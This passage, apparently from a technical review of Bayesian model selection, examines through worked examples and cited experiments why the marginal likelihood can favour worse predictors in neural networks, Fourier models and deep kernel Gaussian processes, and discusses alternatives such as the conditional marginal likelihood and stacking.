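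The ReLU networks trained without weight decay did much worse, with errors of up to 0.76. Units stuck at zero are a more likely cause than overfitting from a weak prior. The worst results came from networks with only two units per layer, while those with four had errors of about 0.3, and overfitting should be worse in the larger networks. Stuck units would also push the error towards about 1, which is the error from predicting the average price for every record.

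The learned prior scales are harder to interpret. Javid and colleagues report average prior standard deviations between about 2.5 and 5.6 for networks with separate precisions for each layer. If these figures are correct as reported, δ was between about 0.03 and 0.16, so priors much weaker than δ = 1 were associated with better predictions. But if the paper inverted these figures, as it probably inverted the noise scale, the learned priors were stronger than δ = 1.

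The same doubt applies to another of the paper's explanations. Models with a δ for each input or hidden unit mostly predicted worse than those with separate precisions for each layer, despite similar training errors. Their reported prior standard deviations were smaller in all but one case, so Javid and colleagues suggested that the stronger priors had switched off useful units. If the reported figures are inverted, these models had weaker priors and may have overfitted instead.

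### Choosing an activation function

Standard nested sampling becomes impractical beyond roughly 100 unknowns. The difficulty lies in drawing from the prior subject to a hard limit on the likelihood, because inside the limit the gradient of the prior gives no information about where the likelihood is higher. Yallup (2026), in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, replaces the hard limit with a soft one. If U is the negative log likelihood and E is the current limit, the method samples weights in proportion to

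prior × (E − U)² for U below E, and zero otherwise

This density falls smoothly to zero at the limit, so its gradient moves the samples towards better fits. The method then lowers E in small steps and uses the samples to measure how much the total weight shrinks at each step. On a Gaussian test problem with 1,000 unknowns and a known answer, the error in the log evidence was −0.21 ± 0.36.

Yallup used the method to choose between tanh and ReLU on five small classification data sets from the UCI public repository of benchmark data. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 units and between 528 and 1,280 weights. The prior precision of each weight was the number of connections into its unit, which was 16 after the first hidden layer. The test score was the posterior predictive log likelihood on a held-out tenth of the data.

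| Data set | Log evidence, tanh minus ReLU | Held-out, tanh | Held-out, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | −6.0 | −0.990 | −0.993 |
| Heart disease | +7.7 | −0.464 | −0.465 |
| Sonar | +5.3 | −0.458 | −0.444 |
| Australian credit | +10.5 | −0.319 | −0.324 |
| Red wine | −37.3 | −0.909 | −0.930 |

On three of the five data sets (glass, sonar and red wine), the activation function with the higher evidence had the lower held-out score. The glass result is close to a tie, but sonar and red wine have the two largest differences in held-out score. On red wine, the evidence was higher for ReLU by a factor of e³⁷, but the held-out score was higher for tanh by 0.021 per point.

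Errors in the sampling are an unlikely explanation. A second method, which gradually raises the influence of the likelihood from zero to full strength, gave log evidence differences within 0.6 nats of those in the table. This method can miss a narrow region that holds most of the posterior. In one of Yallup's artificial tests, it missed a region with 90% of the evidence, so its log evidence estimate was 2.3 nats too low, while the new method found the region. Yallup looked for signs of such a region in the five network posteriors and found none.

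The held-out scores are less certain than the evidence values. Each score comes from a single split of the data, and the reported uncertainties cover only the variation between repeated runs of the sampler. The red wine test set has about 160 wines, so the advantage of tanh is 3.4 nats in total. The sonar test set has only about 21 records, and its total difference is 0.3 nats. A different split could reverse either result. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the network with the higher evidence was the worse one, but it also doesn't support the idea that selecting by exact evidence reliably gives the better network.

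Yallup also tried a Laplace estimate, which gave higher evidence to tanh on all five data sets. It therefore agreed with the sampled networks' held-out scores on four data sets, while the far more accurate sampling estimates agreed on only two. With only five comparisons and mostly tiny differences in score, an inaccurate estimate can easily match the held-out scores more often by chance.

### Weights that follow the prior

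Yallup also kept the prior fixed, so neither experiment shows how lowering δ affects a fully sampled posterior. Some of the effect follows from how a network uses spare units. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) starts with a network that can only represent a straight line through the origin. The network has M hidden units without an activation function, and the line's slope is the sum, over all M units, of input weight times output weight.

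Suppose the data fix the slope at 1. Each weight has a posterior mean of zero, and its posterior variance approaches the prior variance v = 1/δ as M grows. Viewed individually, the weights then look almost unchanged from the prior. The effect of the data appears in the covariance between each unit's input and output weights, which is 1/M. With 100 units, each covariance is only 0.01, but they sum to the slope of 1.

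This example also shows how δ affects the evidence. With many units, the prior on the slope is nearly Gaussian with variance M/δ², so the evidence is close to that of a single-weight model. For 100 units and data that place the slope at 1 ± 0.1, the log evidence relative to the best possible fit is as follows.

| δ | Typical size of a weight | Posterior slope | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 1 ± 0.1 | −2.8 |
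| 1 | 1 | 1 ± 0.1 | −4.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 1 ± 0.1 | −6.9 |

The weights grow tenfold and the log evidence falls by 4.1 nats, while the predictions barely change. Each further tenfold cut in δ lowers the log evidence by 2.3 nats, twice as much as for a single weight, because the slope depends on products of two weights.

For deeper ReLU networks without biases, Kobialka and colleagues derived a relation between the layers. If layer l has dₗ weights with prior precision δₗ, it can be written as

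δₗ × (posterior average of the layer's summed squared weights) = dₗ − c

where c is the same for every layer. Under the prior alone, c would be zero. The data therefore shift this total by the same amount in each layer, and a large layer hardly notices. If c were 20, the average squared weight would be 80% of its prior value in a layer of 100 weights and 99.8% in a layer of 10,000. At δ = 0.0001, a typical weight in the large layer would be about 100, even if much smaller weights could fit the data equally well.

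Kobialka and colleagues checked the pattern with much more sampling than earlier studies, including 10 million samples from 10,000 separate runs for a network with four hidden layers. The weights between hidden layers closely followed their prior. Those in the first and last layers often did not, partly because biases break the symmetry that the relation depends on. Strong correlations between weights remained even in larger networks, so the data still influenced the posterior.

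Spare units can also make sampling more reliable. If all the ReLU units in a layer output zero, the likelihood has no gradient and a sampler can get stuck. In the one-input example with M ReLU units, the probability of this is 2⁻ᴹ, which is 25% for two units and 0.002% for 16. Kobialka and colleagues found that the predictive score of two larger networks stopped improving after about 10 to 20 sampling runs.

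Whether a weak prior harms the predictions depends on whether weight changes that preserve the outputs at the training inputs also preserve them elsewhere. In the straight-line network, moving weight from one unit to another leaves the output unchanged at every input, so the size of the weights doesn't matter. Other changes preserve the outputs only at the training inputs. Under a weak prior, the posterior includes large changes of this kind, so the sampled functions can differ widely from one another between the data points.

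A weak prior can also make a network fit the noise even when its posterior is fully sampled. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no biases, dividing δ by 10 multiplies every function drawn from the prior by about 32 without changing its shape. If the network is flexible enough to fit any targets, and typical prior outputs are far larger than the noise, the average prediction passes close to every training point, as in the linear model with one weight per measurement.

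## Two simple models where the evidence prefers the worse predictor

When the exact evidence and the held-out score ranked Yallup's networks differently, the test sets were too small to rule out chance. Lotfi and colleagues built two simpler examples of the same disagreement. Both models are linear in their weights with Gaussian noise, so the evidence and the posterior predictive have exact formulas, and approximation error cannot explain the disagreement. All held-out scores in this section use the posterior predictive.

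### A Gaussian with an unknown mean

The first model has a single weight w, which is the unknown mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. Each of the N data points is a draw from that Gaussian. The prior on w has mean μ and variance v = 1/δ. If the data points average ȳ, the posterior of w is a Gaussian with

- mean (Nȳ + δμ)/(N + δ)
- variance 1/(N + δ)

The prediction for a new point has the same mean and a variance of 1 + 1/(N + δ). Once δ is far below N, it has almost no effect on either formula, so widening the prior further barely changes the predictions.

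The evidence follows from the fact that all the data points share one w. Before anyone sees the data, each point has variance 1 + v and each pair of points has covariance v. The joint Gaussian density of all N points then gives

log p(D | δ) = F − ½ log(1 + Nv) − ½ N(ȳ − μ)²/(1 + Nv)

where F is the log likelihood of the best-fitting mean, w = ȳ. As v grows, the last term goes to zero, while the middle term approaches −½ log N − ½ log v. Multiplying the prior variance by 100 therefore lowers the log evidence by ½ log 100 = 2.3 nats, the same cost as for a well-determined weight in the linear model.

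The table shows the results of these formulas for 20 data points that average exactly 1, with a true mean of 1 and a prior centred on zero. The log evidence is relative to F.

| δ | Posterior mean | Held-out score | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | −1.473 | −3.88 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −1.421 | −2.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.420 | −3.81 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | −1.420 | −6.10 |

From δ = 0.01 to δ = 0.0001, the log evidence falls by 2.3 nats while the held-out score stays the same to three decimals. Between the first and last rows, the prior with the higher evidence predicts worse, as in the linear model. The prior with δ = 10 pulls the estimate a third of the way to zero and gives the worst predictions of the four, but its log evidence is 2.2 nats higher than that of the widest prior, which predicts as well as any. Someone who considered these two priors equally likely beforehand would now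 favour the worse predictor by about nine to one.

Lotfi and colleagues produced the same reversal with a narrow, misplaced prior (mean 2, variance 0.07). This prior led to a poor fit but still had higher evidence than a wide prior whose predictions almost matched those of the prior with the highest evidence.

### Scoring one data point at a time

The chain rule of probability, which splits the log evidence into one posterior predictive score for each point given the earlier ones, shows where the lost nats go:

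log p(D) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + log p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The first term uses the bare prior, the last uses all the other data, and both have the same weight in the sum.

In the Gaussian example, the first prediction has variance 1 + v, and the second has variance 1 + 1/(1 + δ), which is close to 2 for any wide prior. Raising v from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the first variance by 99 but changes the second by only half a percent, so nearly all of the 2.3 nats come from predicting the first point. With 1,000 points the total loss is still 2.3 nats, although by then the prior has no practical effect on the next prediction.

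Plotting the log predictive probability of each point against the number of points already seen gives a learning curve, and the log evidence is the area under it. Lotfi and colleagues drew these curves for several prior variances and found that the predictions were almost indistinguishable after five data points. The evidence was still much higher for a variance of 0.6, because that prior best predicted the first point.

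They used the same example against a claim by Lyle and colleagues (2020) that models that train faster have higher evidence. The wide prior needed fewer data points than the narrow, misplaced one to reach accurate predictions, but it had lower evidence. The log evidence is the area under the learning curve, which depends on where the curve starts as well as how quickly it rises, and the wide prior's curve started much lower.

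Choosing the wrong prior does little lasting harm in this example, because all the priors lead to the same predictions once there are enough data. The second example compares models whose predictions continue to differ as data accumulate.

### A Fourier series with nine frequencies

A Fourier series of order D is a sum of waves with D different frequencies:

f(x) = Σ [a_d sin(dx) + b_d cos(dx)], for d = 1 to D

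Lotfi and colleagues generated data from a series of order 9. They drew the weights a_d and b_d from Gaussians with standard deviation 1/d², so the faster waves were much smaller than the slower ones. They drew 100 inputs at random between 0 and 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

They fitted two models, one of order 3 with six weights and one of order 9 with 18, and gave every weight a prior with δ = 1. Only the order-9 model can represent the true function exactly. With 100 points, it fitted the true function much better than the order-3 model, whose curve was too simple. But the log evidence was 53.8 for order 3 and 28.9 for order 9. That difference of 24.9 nats corresponds to odds of about 65 billion to one in favour of the worse predictor.

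A prior with δ = 1 is far too weak for the fast waves, though it is not especially weak compared with the priors in the earlier examples. At d = 9, the true weights have a standard deviation of 1/81, so a prior variance of 1 is 6,561 times too large. Lotfi and colleagues fixed the model by setting each weight's prior variance to 1/d⁴, the variance used to generate it, so the precision is δ = d⁴. The next table compares random functions from the three priors. The typical slope is the standard deviation of the slope at any input.

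| Model | Prior variance of f(x) | Typical slope | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 3, δ = 1 | 3 | 3.7 | 53.8 |
| Order 9, δ = 1 | 9 | 17 | 28.9 |
| Order 9, δ = d⁴ | 1.08 | 1.2 | comparable to order 3 |

Under the original order-9 prior, curves are typically about 14 times as steep as the real one. Ten points spread evenly over the interval are 0.1 apart, and a function drawn from this prior typically changes by about 1.7 from one point to the next. Each point therefore gives little information about its neighbours, so the model needs many points to predict well.

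The repaired model had the highest evidence of the three. After 100 points, its predictions were almost identical to the original order-9 model's. Its learning curve was close to the order-3 model's with few data and close to the original order-9 model's with many. The problem was therefore the prior variances, not the number of weights.

If the data determined all 18 weights precisely, the mismatch in variances would lower the original model's log evidence by about 43 nats. The actual gap was nearer 25, probably because the waves overlap heavily on such a short interval, so the data determine fewer than 18 combinations of the weights. In the same idealised case, tuning a single shared δ would recover only 11 of the 43 nats, because the best value, about δ = 8, is still too strong for the slow waves and too weak for the fast ones.

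### When the ranking reverses

The learning curves of the two original models cross at about 50 points (one of the paper's captions gives 60). The order-3 model predicts the next point better before the crossing, and the order-9 model does afterwards. The evidence still favours order 3 until there are 297 points, so from about 50 to 296 points it favours the worse predictor.

At 100 points the order-9 model is 24.9 nats behind, and it catches up over the next 197 points, so it gains about 0.13 nats per point on average. At that rate it could have recovered only a few nats between 50 and 100 points, so nearly all of its deficit comes from the first 50 predictions. If its advantage per point were half as large, it would need about twice as many additional points to catch up, so the evidence takes longest to favor the better predictor when the models differ only slightly.

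With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, we would expect a loss of 0.13 nats per point if the order-3 curve missed the true function by about 0.05, half the noise standard deviation. The order-3 model is a worse predictor, but not a terrible one, and the odds of 65 billion to one are very misleading about the size of the difference.

Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, distinguishes the two faults in these models. Prior-data conflict means that the prior is inconsistent with the observed data, and its effect fades as the data set grows. Misspecification means that no setting of the weights reproduces the process that generated the data, and its effect remains. The order-9 model has prior-data conflict, and the order-3 model is misspecified. Both faults lower the evidence, but only misspecification matters for predictions from a large data set.

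### The conditional marginal likelihood

One way to reduce the influence of the prior is to leave the early terms out of the sum. The conditional marginal likelihood is the log probability of the later part of the training data given the earlier part:

log p(yₘ, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁) = Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), for i = m to n

Unlike the evidence, the conditional marginal likelihood depends on the order of the data, so Lotfi and colleagues average it over random orderings. It is also easier to estimate by sampling, because weights drawn from the posterior given the earlier points usually fit the later ones reasonably well, whereas weights drawn from a wide prior almost never fit the data.

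For the Fourier data, they conditioned on 85 points and averaged over 200 orderings. They report values of 28.9 for order 9 and 11.45 for order 3, so the ranking now matches the quality of the predictions. But 28.9 cannot be right. With noise of 0.1, the log density of a single point is at most 1.38, so the remaining 15 or 16 points can contribute at most about 22 nats. The number also equals the order-9 model's full log evidence, which suggests a copying error.

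Two rough calculations suggest that the order-9 model's value is between 13 and 14 nats. A model that knew the true function would score 0.88 nats per point on average, or 13 to 14 nats in total. If the order-9 model gains 0.13 nats per point over the order-3 model, as the reversal at 297 points implies, its value should be about 2 nats above 11.45. The conditional marginal likelihood therefore still ranks the models correctly, but by about 2 nats rather than 17.

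The conditional marginal likelihood is close to an ordinary held-out score, but it differs because the model is updated on each later point after predicting it. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two data points and two equally likely settings of the weights. The first setting gives the points probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the second gives them 0.9 and 0.1. An ordinary held-out score averages over the settings separately for each point, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The joint probability is only 0.09, because after the first point the posterior shifts towards the second setting, which predicts the other point badly.

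The result also depends on how many points one conditions on. Kirsch warns that the conditional marginal likelihood can prefer the worse model when there are few data and the less misspecified model has more prior-data conflict. The Fourier models fit that description. If one conditioned on only ten of the 100 points, the sum would still include about 40 predictions on which order 3 did better. A cut-off after the learning curves cross at 50 points avoids this, but one has to inspect the curves first to find the crossing. How well the score works for image networks is disputed.

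### The evidence as cross-validation

Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that the evidence is itself a form of cross-validation. In leave-p-out cross-validation, one removes p of the n data points, fits the model to the rest and averages the log predictive scores of the removed points. One then repeats this for every possible choice of p points and averages the results. If S(p) is the final average, the theorem is

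log p(D) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

The log evidence is therefore n times the average of S(p) over all values of p.

When the order of the data carries no information, the chain rule gives the same total for every ordering, so we can prove this by averaging each term over all orderings. The last term becomes the average score of a random point given all the others, which is the leave-one-out cross-validation score, S(1). The term before it becomes the average score given n − 2 of the others, S(2). The first term becomes S(n), the average score with no training data.

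This result shows exactly where the evidence is weak, although people sometimes cite it in support of the evidence because cross-validation is a respected way to measure prediction. Leave-one-out cross-validation measures how well a model predicts when it has nearly all the data, whereas the evidence averages over every training-set size from 0 to n − 1. As Fong and Holmes point out, a tenth of its terms come from predictions that use less than 5% of the data on average. For the Fourier data with 100 points, half of the terms come from training sets smaller than 50, where the order-3 model was better. A modeller who will use all 100 points has little reason to give these terms the same weight as the others.

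Fong and Holmes tested the effect of the prior using 100 points scattered around a straight line, with a noise variance of 1. They compared a constant, a line and a quadratic curve. They gave all three the same wide prior on the intercept and varied δ for the other coefficients. The cross-validation columns exclude scores from training sets smaller than half the data and are rescaled to the size of the full log evidence.

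| Model | Evidence, δ = 1 | Evidence, δ = 0.0001 | Cross-validation, δ = 1 | Cross-validation, δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −158.82 | −158.82 | −153.21 | −153.21 |
| Line | −156.26 | −160.81 | −149.66 | −149.68 |
| Quadratic | −157.80 | −166.93 | −150.04 | −150.08 |

Weakening the prior lowers the log evidence by about 4.6 nats (½ log 10,000) for each coefficient. This is enough to make the evidence higher for the constant than for the line, which is the correct model. The cross-validation scores of the line and the quadratic change by only 0.02 and 0.04, and the line still scores about 3.5 nats above the constant and about 0.4 above the quadratic. So at δ = 0.0001 the evidence is again highest for the worse predictor, this time in a set of models that includes the right one.

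Fong and Holmes therefore recommend using part of the data for preparatory training and scoring only the later predictions. Averaged over all orderings, this score equals the conditional marginal likelihood. They suggest reporting the early scores separately to assess the prior. Their defaults include training on 10% or 50% of the data first. On the Fourier problem, 50% would start the scoring at the crossing point, while 10% would start it much too early.

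Leaving out terms has a drawback in principle. Fong and Holmes proved that the log predictive score is the only score of its kind whose sum over all the data never depends on the order of the points. Once a modeller sets some points aside for training, the total depends on which ones, unless the modeller averages over the choices.

### Two views of the prior's influence

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the evidence correctly measures how likely a prior was to generate the data, and that it ought to be sensitive to the prior. In their view, the mistake is using it to predict how well a model will do after training.

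Their example of a proper use of the evidence is explaining the orbit of Mercury, which Newton's theory did not fully do. Early in the twentieth century, the proposed explanations included an undiscovered planet, orbital debris and a change to Newton's law. Each could have accommodated many orbits, whereas general relativity allowed essentially only the observed one, so its evidence is much higher. The comparison should be based on prior predictions because no one wants to know how general relativity would predict after fitting its parameters to the orbit.

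Others see the sensitivity as a defect, and Lotfi and colleagues list the statistician Andrew Gelman among these critics. When a modeller picks a weak prior for convenience, its width changes the evidence but hardly affects the posterior, so a comparison with a rival model depends on an arbitrary number.

The Fourier example supports part of each argument. The evidence favours the order-9 prior that generated the data over the other order-9 prior by at least 25 nats. After 100 points the two make almost identical predictions, so a held-out score would barely distinguish them. The evidence works very well here for the purpose Lotfi and colleagues defend.

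The defence is weaker when the choice is between order 3 and order 9 with δ = 1. Neither prior generated the data. The order-3 prior was far more likely to produce them, but a scientist would probably want to know how many frequencies the signal contains, and on that question the evidence gives the wrong answer with apparent near certainty. Unlike general relativity, the hypothesis "there are nine frequencies" doesn't determine how large the waves should be, so the result depends on what the modeller assumes about their size. Using the evidence only to test hypotheses therefore doesn't avoid the problem unless the prior is a serious part of the hypothesis.

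The critics' objection also needs a qualification. An excessively wide prior harms only the first few predictions in the Gaussian example, but in the Fourier example it made the order-9 model predict worse than a much simpler one for about the first 50 points, and the repair removed that disadvantage. The low evidence indicated a real fault, even though that fault no longer affected predictions at 100 points.

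Averaging the models would not have helped. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's predictions in proportion to its evidence. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, explain that this is optimal for prediction only when one of the candidates generated the data. The order-9 model contains the true function, so with unlimited data it would receive all the weight. At 100 points it receives almost none, because the true parameters are very atypical of its prior. Waxman and colleagues favour stacking, which chooses the model weights that give the combined model the best predictive score on held-out data. That score doesn't depend on how each model would have predicted from its prior alone.

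### Keeping the prior stable as a model grows

The repair to the order-9 model is an example of a more general method. Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, recommend what they call predictively consistent priors, which keep the spread of a model's prior predictions stable as the modeller adds components. With δ = 1 for every weight, the prior variance of the Fourier function equals its order, so it triples from 3 to 9 between the two models. Each unit-variance prior looks harmless on its own, and the problem appears only when one considers all the weights together. With δ = d⁴, the variance of the function barely changes, from 1.07 to 1.08.

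Riha and colleagues tested such priors in linear and logistic regression, stepwise variable selection and nonlinear models. The larger models usually predicted new data at least as well as the smaller ones a selection method chose, and when they did worse, the difference was usually negligible. In some cases, selecting a smaller model gave worse predictions than keeping the largest one.

They conclude that when a simpler model does win, the larger model's prior may be the problem, and they advise checking it before discarding the larger model. For the Fourier series, this check requires no data, only a rough idea of how steep the curve should be. A typical slope of 17 would have shown that the prior was too weak for the fast waves.

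## Models that overfit the evidence itself

In the Fourier example, choosing each weight's precision by hand fixed the order-9 model. A modeller who did not know the right precisions could set all 18, and the prior means, by maximising the evidence. But every extra setting is another number fitted to the training data, and with enough of them, maximising the evidence becomes ordinary maximum likelihood.

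### The prior with the highest possible evidence

Let π be any prior on the weights, and let L be the highest likelihood that any weights achieve. The evidence is an average of likelihoods, and an average cannot exceed the largest value:

p(D | π) = ∫ p(D | w) π(w) dw ≤ L

The two sides are equal only if π puts all its probability on weights whose likelihood is L. The prior with the highest evidence is therefore a spike on a maximum-likelihood solution, or a mixture of spikes if there are several. The likelihood is the same wherever this prior has probability, so the posterior equals the prior. The KL penalty is then zero, and the log evidence equals the maximum training log likelihood.

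Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, proved this result for a variational method that fits the prior and the posterior together. They assumed that some setting of the weights reaches the maximum likelihood. In classification with separable data, this holds only if the size of the weights is limited. Without a limit, a spike can still bring the log evidence arbitrarily close to zero.

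In the Snelson regression problem with σ² = 0.1 and a true noise variance of 0.09, a prior concentrated on a single network that passes through every training point has a log evidence of +0.23 per point, compared with −0.22 for a prior concentrated on the true function. Over 150 points, the evidence favours the overfitted network by about 68 nats, even though that network predicts new data worse than the true function does. A Gaussian prior with a free mean and variance for each weight can come arbitrarily close to a prior concentrated on the overfitted network.

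### A Gaussian process with a learned mean

Lotfi and colleagues produced this failure in a model whose evidence has an exact formula. They drew 100 evenly spaced points from a smooth Gaussian process and trained two models on the first 50. The first was a standard Gaussian process with a constant prior mean. The second used the output of a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 units as its prior mean, and they chose the network's roughly 2,700 weights by maximising the evidence.

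The standard model gave reasonable predictions beyond the training points, with error bars that looked about right. The model with the learned mean fitted the training points closely, but its predictions beyond them were wrong and very confident.

The formula for the log evidence shows why nothing held the network back. If m is the vector of prior means at the training inputs and K is the matrix of prior covariances between the function's values there, then

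log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m) − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (N/2) log 2π

The first term measures the fit. The determinant in the second measures the volume of data sets that the prior covers, so it penalises a prior that spreads its probability widely. The mean m appears only in the first term, because moving a Gaussian does not change its volume. The network can therefore move m towards the data without increasing the penalty.

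Once m passes through every training point, the first term is zero whatever the covariance. Dividing K and σ² by 100 then raises the log evidence by 2.3 nats per point, or 115 nats for 50 points. Maximising the evidence therefore shrinks the error bars, which is why they are so narrow where there is no data.

Lotfi and colleagues point out that Iwata and Ghahramani had proposed a similar model in 2017 and expected its Bayesian treatment to reduce overfitting. They also use the example to argue against MacKay's advice to look for new models when evidence and test error correlate poorly, because a wider search can find models that are better only at overfitting the evidence.

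### Deep kernel learning

The determinant term in the evidence penalises a flexible covariance but not a flexible mean. Deep kernel learning puts the network in the covariance. A kernel is the function that gives the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs. A deep kernel passes both inputs through a network g, then applies a standard kernel to the resulting features. The modeller treats the network's weights as kernel settings and chooses them by maximising the evidence. The method's developers expected the evidence to control the model's complexity without further regularisation.

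*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) tested that expectation on 200 points from the Snelson data. Its deep kernel used a network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two output features. The fitted curve was jagged and extrapolated wildly. A standard Gaussian process gave a smooth fit, and even an ordinary network of the same depth, trained on squared error, overfitted less than the deep kernel.

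They then compared a standard Gaussian process with two deep kernels on five regression data sets, averaging over 20 random splits. They trained one deep kernel on all the data at every step (full batch) and the other on small random subsets (minibatches). Each cell of the table gives the log evidence per training point, followed by the held-out log likelihood. Some evidence values are lower bounds. The held-out scores use the Gaussian process's posterior predictive, with the network's weights fixed.

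| Data set | Standard Gaussian process | Deep kernel, full batch | Deep kernel, minibatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −1.66, −0.33 | 2.47, −67.55 | 0.47, −1.12 |
| Energy | −0.07, 0.15 | 3.01, −2.63 | 1.21, 1.22 |
| Kin40k | 0.14, 0.33 | 1.41, 1.33 | 2.62, 1.73 |
| Power | 0.01, 0.07 | 0.57, −0.02 | 0.25, 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.06, −1.00 | −0.32, −1.86 | −0.35, −1.29 |

On four of the five data sets, the model with the highest evidence had the lowest held-out score. On the fifth, Kin40k, the evidence and the held-out score ranked all three models in the same order. Ober and colleagues suggest that Kin40k has little noise and is easy for a deep model.

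On Boston, the full-batch deep kernel's log evidence was about 1,900 nats higher in total than the standard Gaussian process's. Its root mean squared error on held-out data was only slightly worse, at 0.41 against 0.37. Its very poor score of −67.55 came mostly from overconfidence, because its training error was nearly zero and so its noise estimate was almost zero too.

Ober and colleagues conclude that using the evidence can be worse than not being Bayesian. Their results support that claim, but not the stronger claim that it is usually worse. The full-batch deep kernel had a lower held-out log likelihood than an ordinary full-batch network on three of the five data sets. On Boston, the ordinary network did even worse than the deep kernel, with a held-out log likelihood of −132.

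### Does the fit term still matter?

Ober and colleagues explain the failure with a short calculation. Most kernels include an overall scale τ², which the modeller also fits. Write the noise variance as a multiple of τ², so that K + σ²I = τ²A, where A depends on the network and the other settings. With a prior mean of zero, the log evidence is, up to a constant,

−yᵀA⁻¹y / 2τ² − (N/2) log τ² − ½ log det A

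Setting the derivative with respect to τ² to zero gives τ² = yᵀA⁻¹y / N. Substituting this into the fit term makes it exactly −N/2 for any kernel, so any difference in evidence between two fully trained kernels must come from the other two terms. In the Snelson runs, with N = 200, the fit term settled near −100.

They argue that τ² cannot fall much, so the optimiser mainly reduces det A. It can do so by making the training points highly correlated under the prior, because a matrix with nearly identical rows has a determinant close to zero. The fitted deep kernels had correlations close to 1 across the whole input range, and fits with less correlation had lower evidence.

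Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that τ² is not a free constant. Its best value depends on the data and the kernel, and substituting it into the second term gives

−(N/2) log(yᵀA⁻¹y / N) − ½ log det A

The first logarithm still includes the fit to the data. If it did not, they add, a standard Gaussian process would also end up with extreme correlations and its curves would look almost straight, which they do not in practice.

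The algebra in the reply correctly shows that the data still constrain the kernel, but it does not show that a deep kernel is safe. In a standard kernel, raising all the correlations makes wiggly data hard to fit, so yᵀA⁻¹y grows. A deep kernel can avoid this increase by rearranging the inputs. Suppose the network learns a feature equal to the training target. The targets, including their noise, then lie on a straight line in that feature. A kernel with correlations close to 1 can fit a straight line perfectly, so both terms of the marginal likelihood improve together.

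Wilson and colleagues accept that the evidence can overfit and that deep kernels need careful training. They recommend measures such as pretraining the network, weight decay or a fully Bayesian treatment, but report no new experiments in their reply. They also suggest the conditional marginal likelihood, which Lotfi and colleagues found to improve deep kernels on small data sets. It can overfit in the same way, however, because the optimiser still fits the later points.

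Lotfi and colleagues found a trace of the same bias with a standard kernel. They generated 100 data sets with a known length scale, the distance over which the function's values stay correlated. With fewer than about 20 points, maximising the evidence consistently overestimated the length scale. The bias disappeared as the number of points grew.

*Scalable Deep Basis Kernel Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Yuchi and Xie, 2025) derives the limit of a completely flexible kernel. It maximises the expected log evidence over all covariance matrices K, averaging over possible noise. If the noise variance is constant, the best K is f fᵀ, where f is the vector of true function values. Every function drawn from this prior is a multiple of the true one at the training inputs, so only its scale is uncertain. The collapse therefore does not require fitting noise. With a single real data set, the noisy targets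 replace f, and the kernel also fits the noise.

### Repairs for deep kernels

The most direct fix is to average over the network's weights instead of optimising them, which restores the Occam penalty for fitting them. Ober and colleagues did this on the Snelson data with HMC and a weight prior of δ = 1, and the overfitting disappeared. On a larger task, predicting age from photographs of faces, they used an approximate sampler that needs less computation. The held-out log likelihood was 0.42, compared with −4.74 for a deep kernel with optimised weights.

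Using minibatches takes even less computation. Ober and colleagues attribute much of the practical success of deep kernels to the random noise that small batches add to training, rather than to higher evidence. When they doubled the batch size on the face data from 100 to 200, the lower bound on the log evidence rose from 1.03 to 1.43 per image, but the held-out log likelihood fell from −4.74 to −10.43. The squared error improved slightly, so the drop in likelihood again came from worse error bars.

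Zhu and colleagues replace the evidence with an objective that scores the predictive distribution directly, plus a penalty that spreads the prior variance more evenly over the inputs. On ten data sets, they also compare two deep kernels of the same type, one trained on a lower bound of the evidence and the other on an earlier predictive objective. The kernel trained on the earlier predictive objective had a better held-out log likelihood on all ten. Their own models improved on that kernel in most cases, but by a smaller margin.

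Other work limits what the network can do:

- *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) limits how sharply the network's features can change with its inputs, as part of a design meant to stop it from mapping different inputs to the same features.
- *DTI-GP* (2025), a model of which drugs act on which proteins, computes most of its features in advance and trains the rest with minibatches.
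- Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Deep Additive Kernel Learning to Last-Layer Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a sum of one-dimensional kernels, which they treat as a Bayesian last layer. They report less overfitting, though their main aim was to reduce the computation.

### Deep ensembles as empirical Bayes

Deep ensembles, a popular and successful method, use something very similar to the spike prior, even though that prior seems likely to give bad predictions. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained by maximum likelihood from different random starts, and its prediction is the average of their predicted probabilities.

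Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues observe that if every network in a deep ensemble reaches the maximum likelihood, a prior that puts equal probability on each network and none elsewhere has the highest possible evidence. The posterior is then the same as the prior, so averaging the networks' predictions is exact Bayesian prediction under that prior. In this sense, deep ensembles perform empirical Bayes with a completely flexible prior.

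The equivalence is exact only for ideal training. Suppose two networks trained on 50,000 images differ in training log likelihood by 0.001 per image. The total difference is 50 nats, so the exact posterior would give almost all the weight to the network with the higher likelihood, while a real ensemble would still weight them equally.

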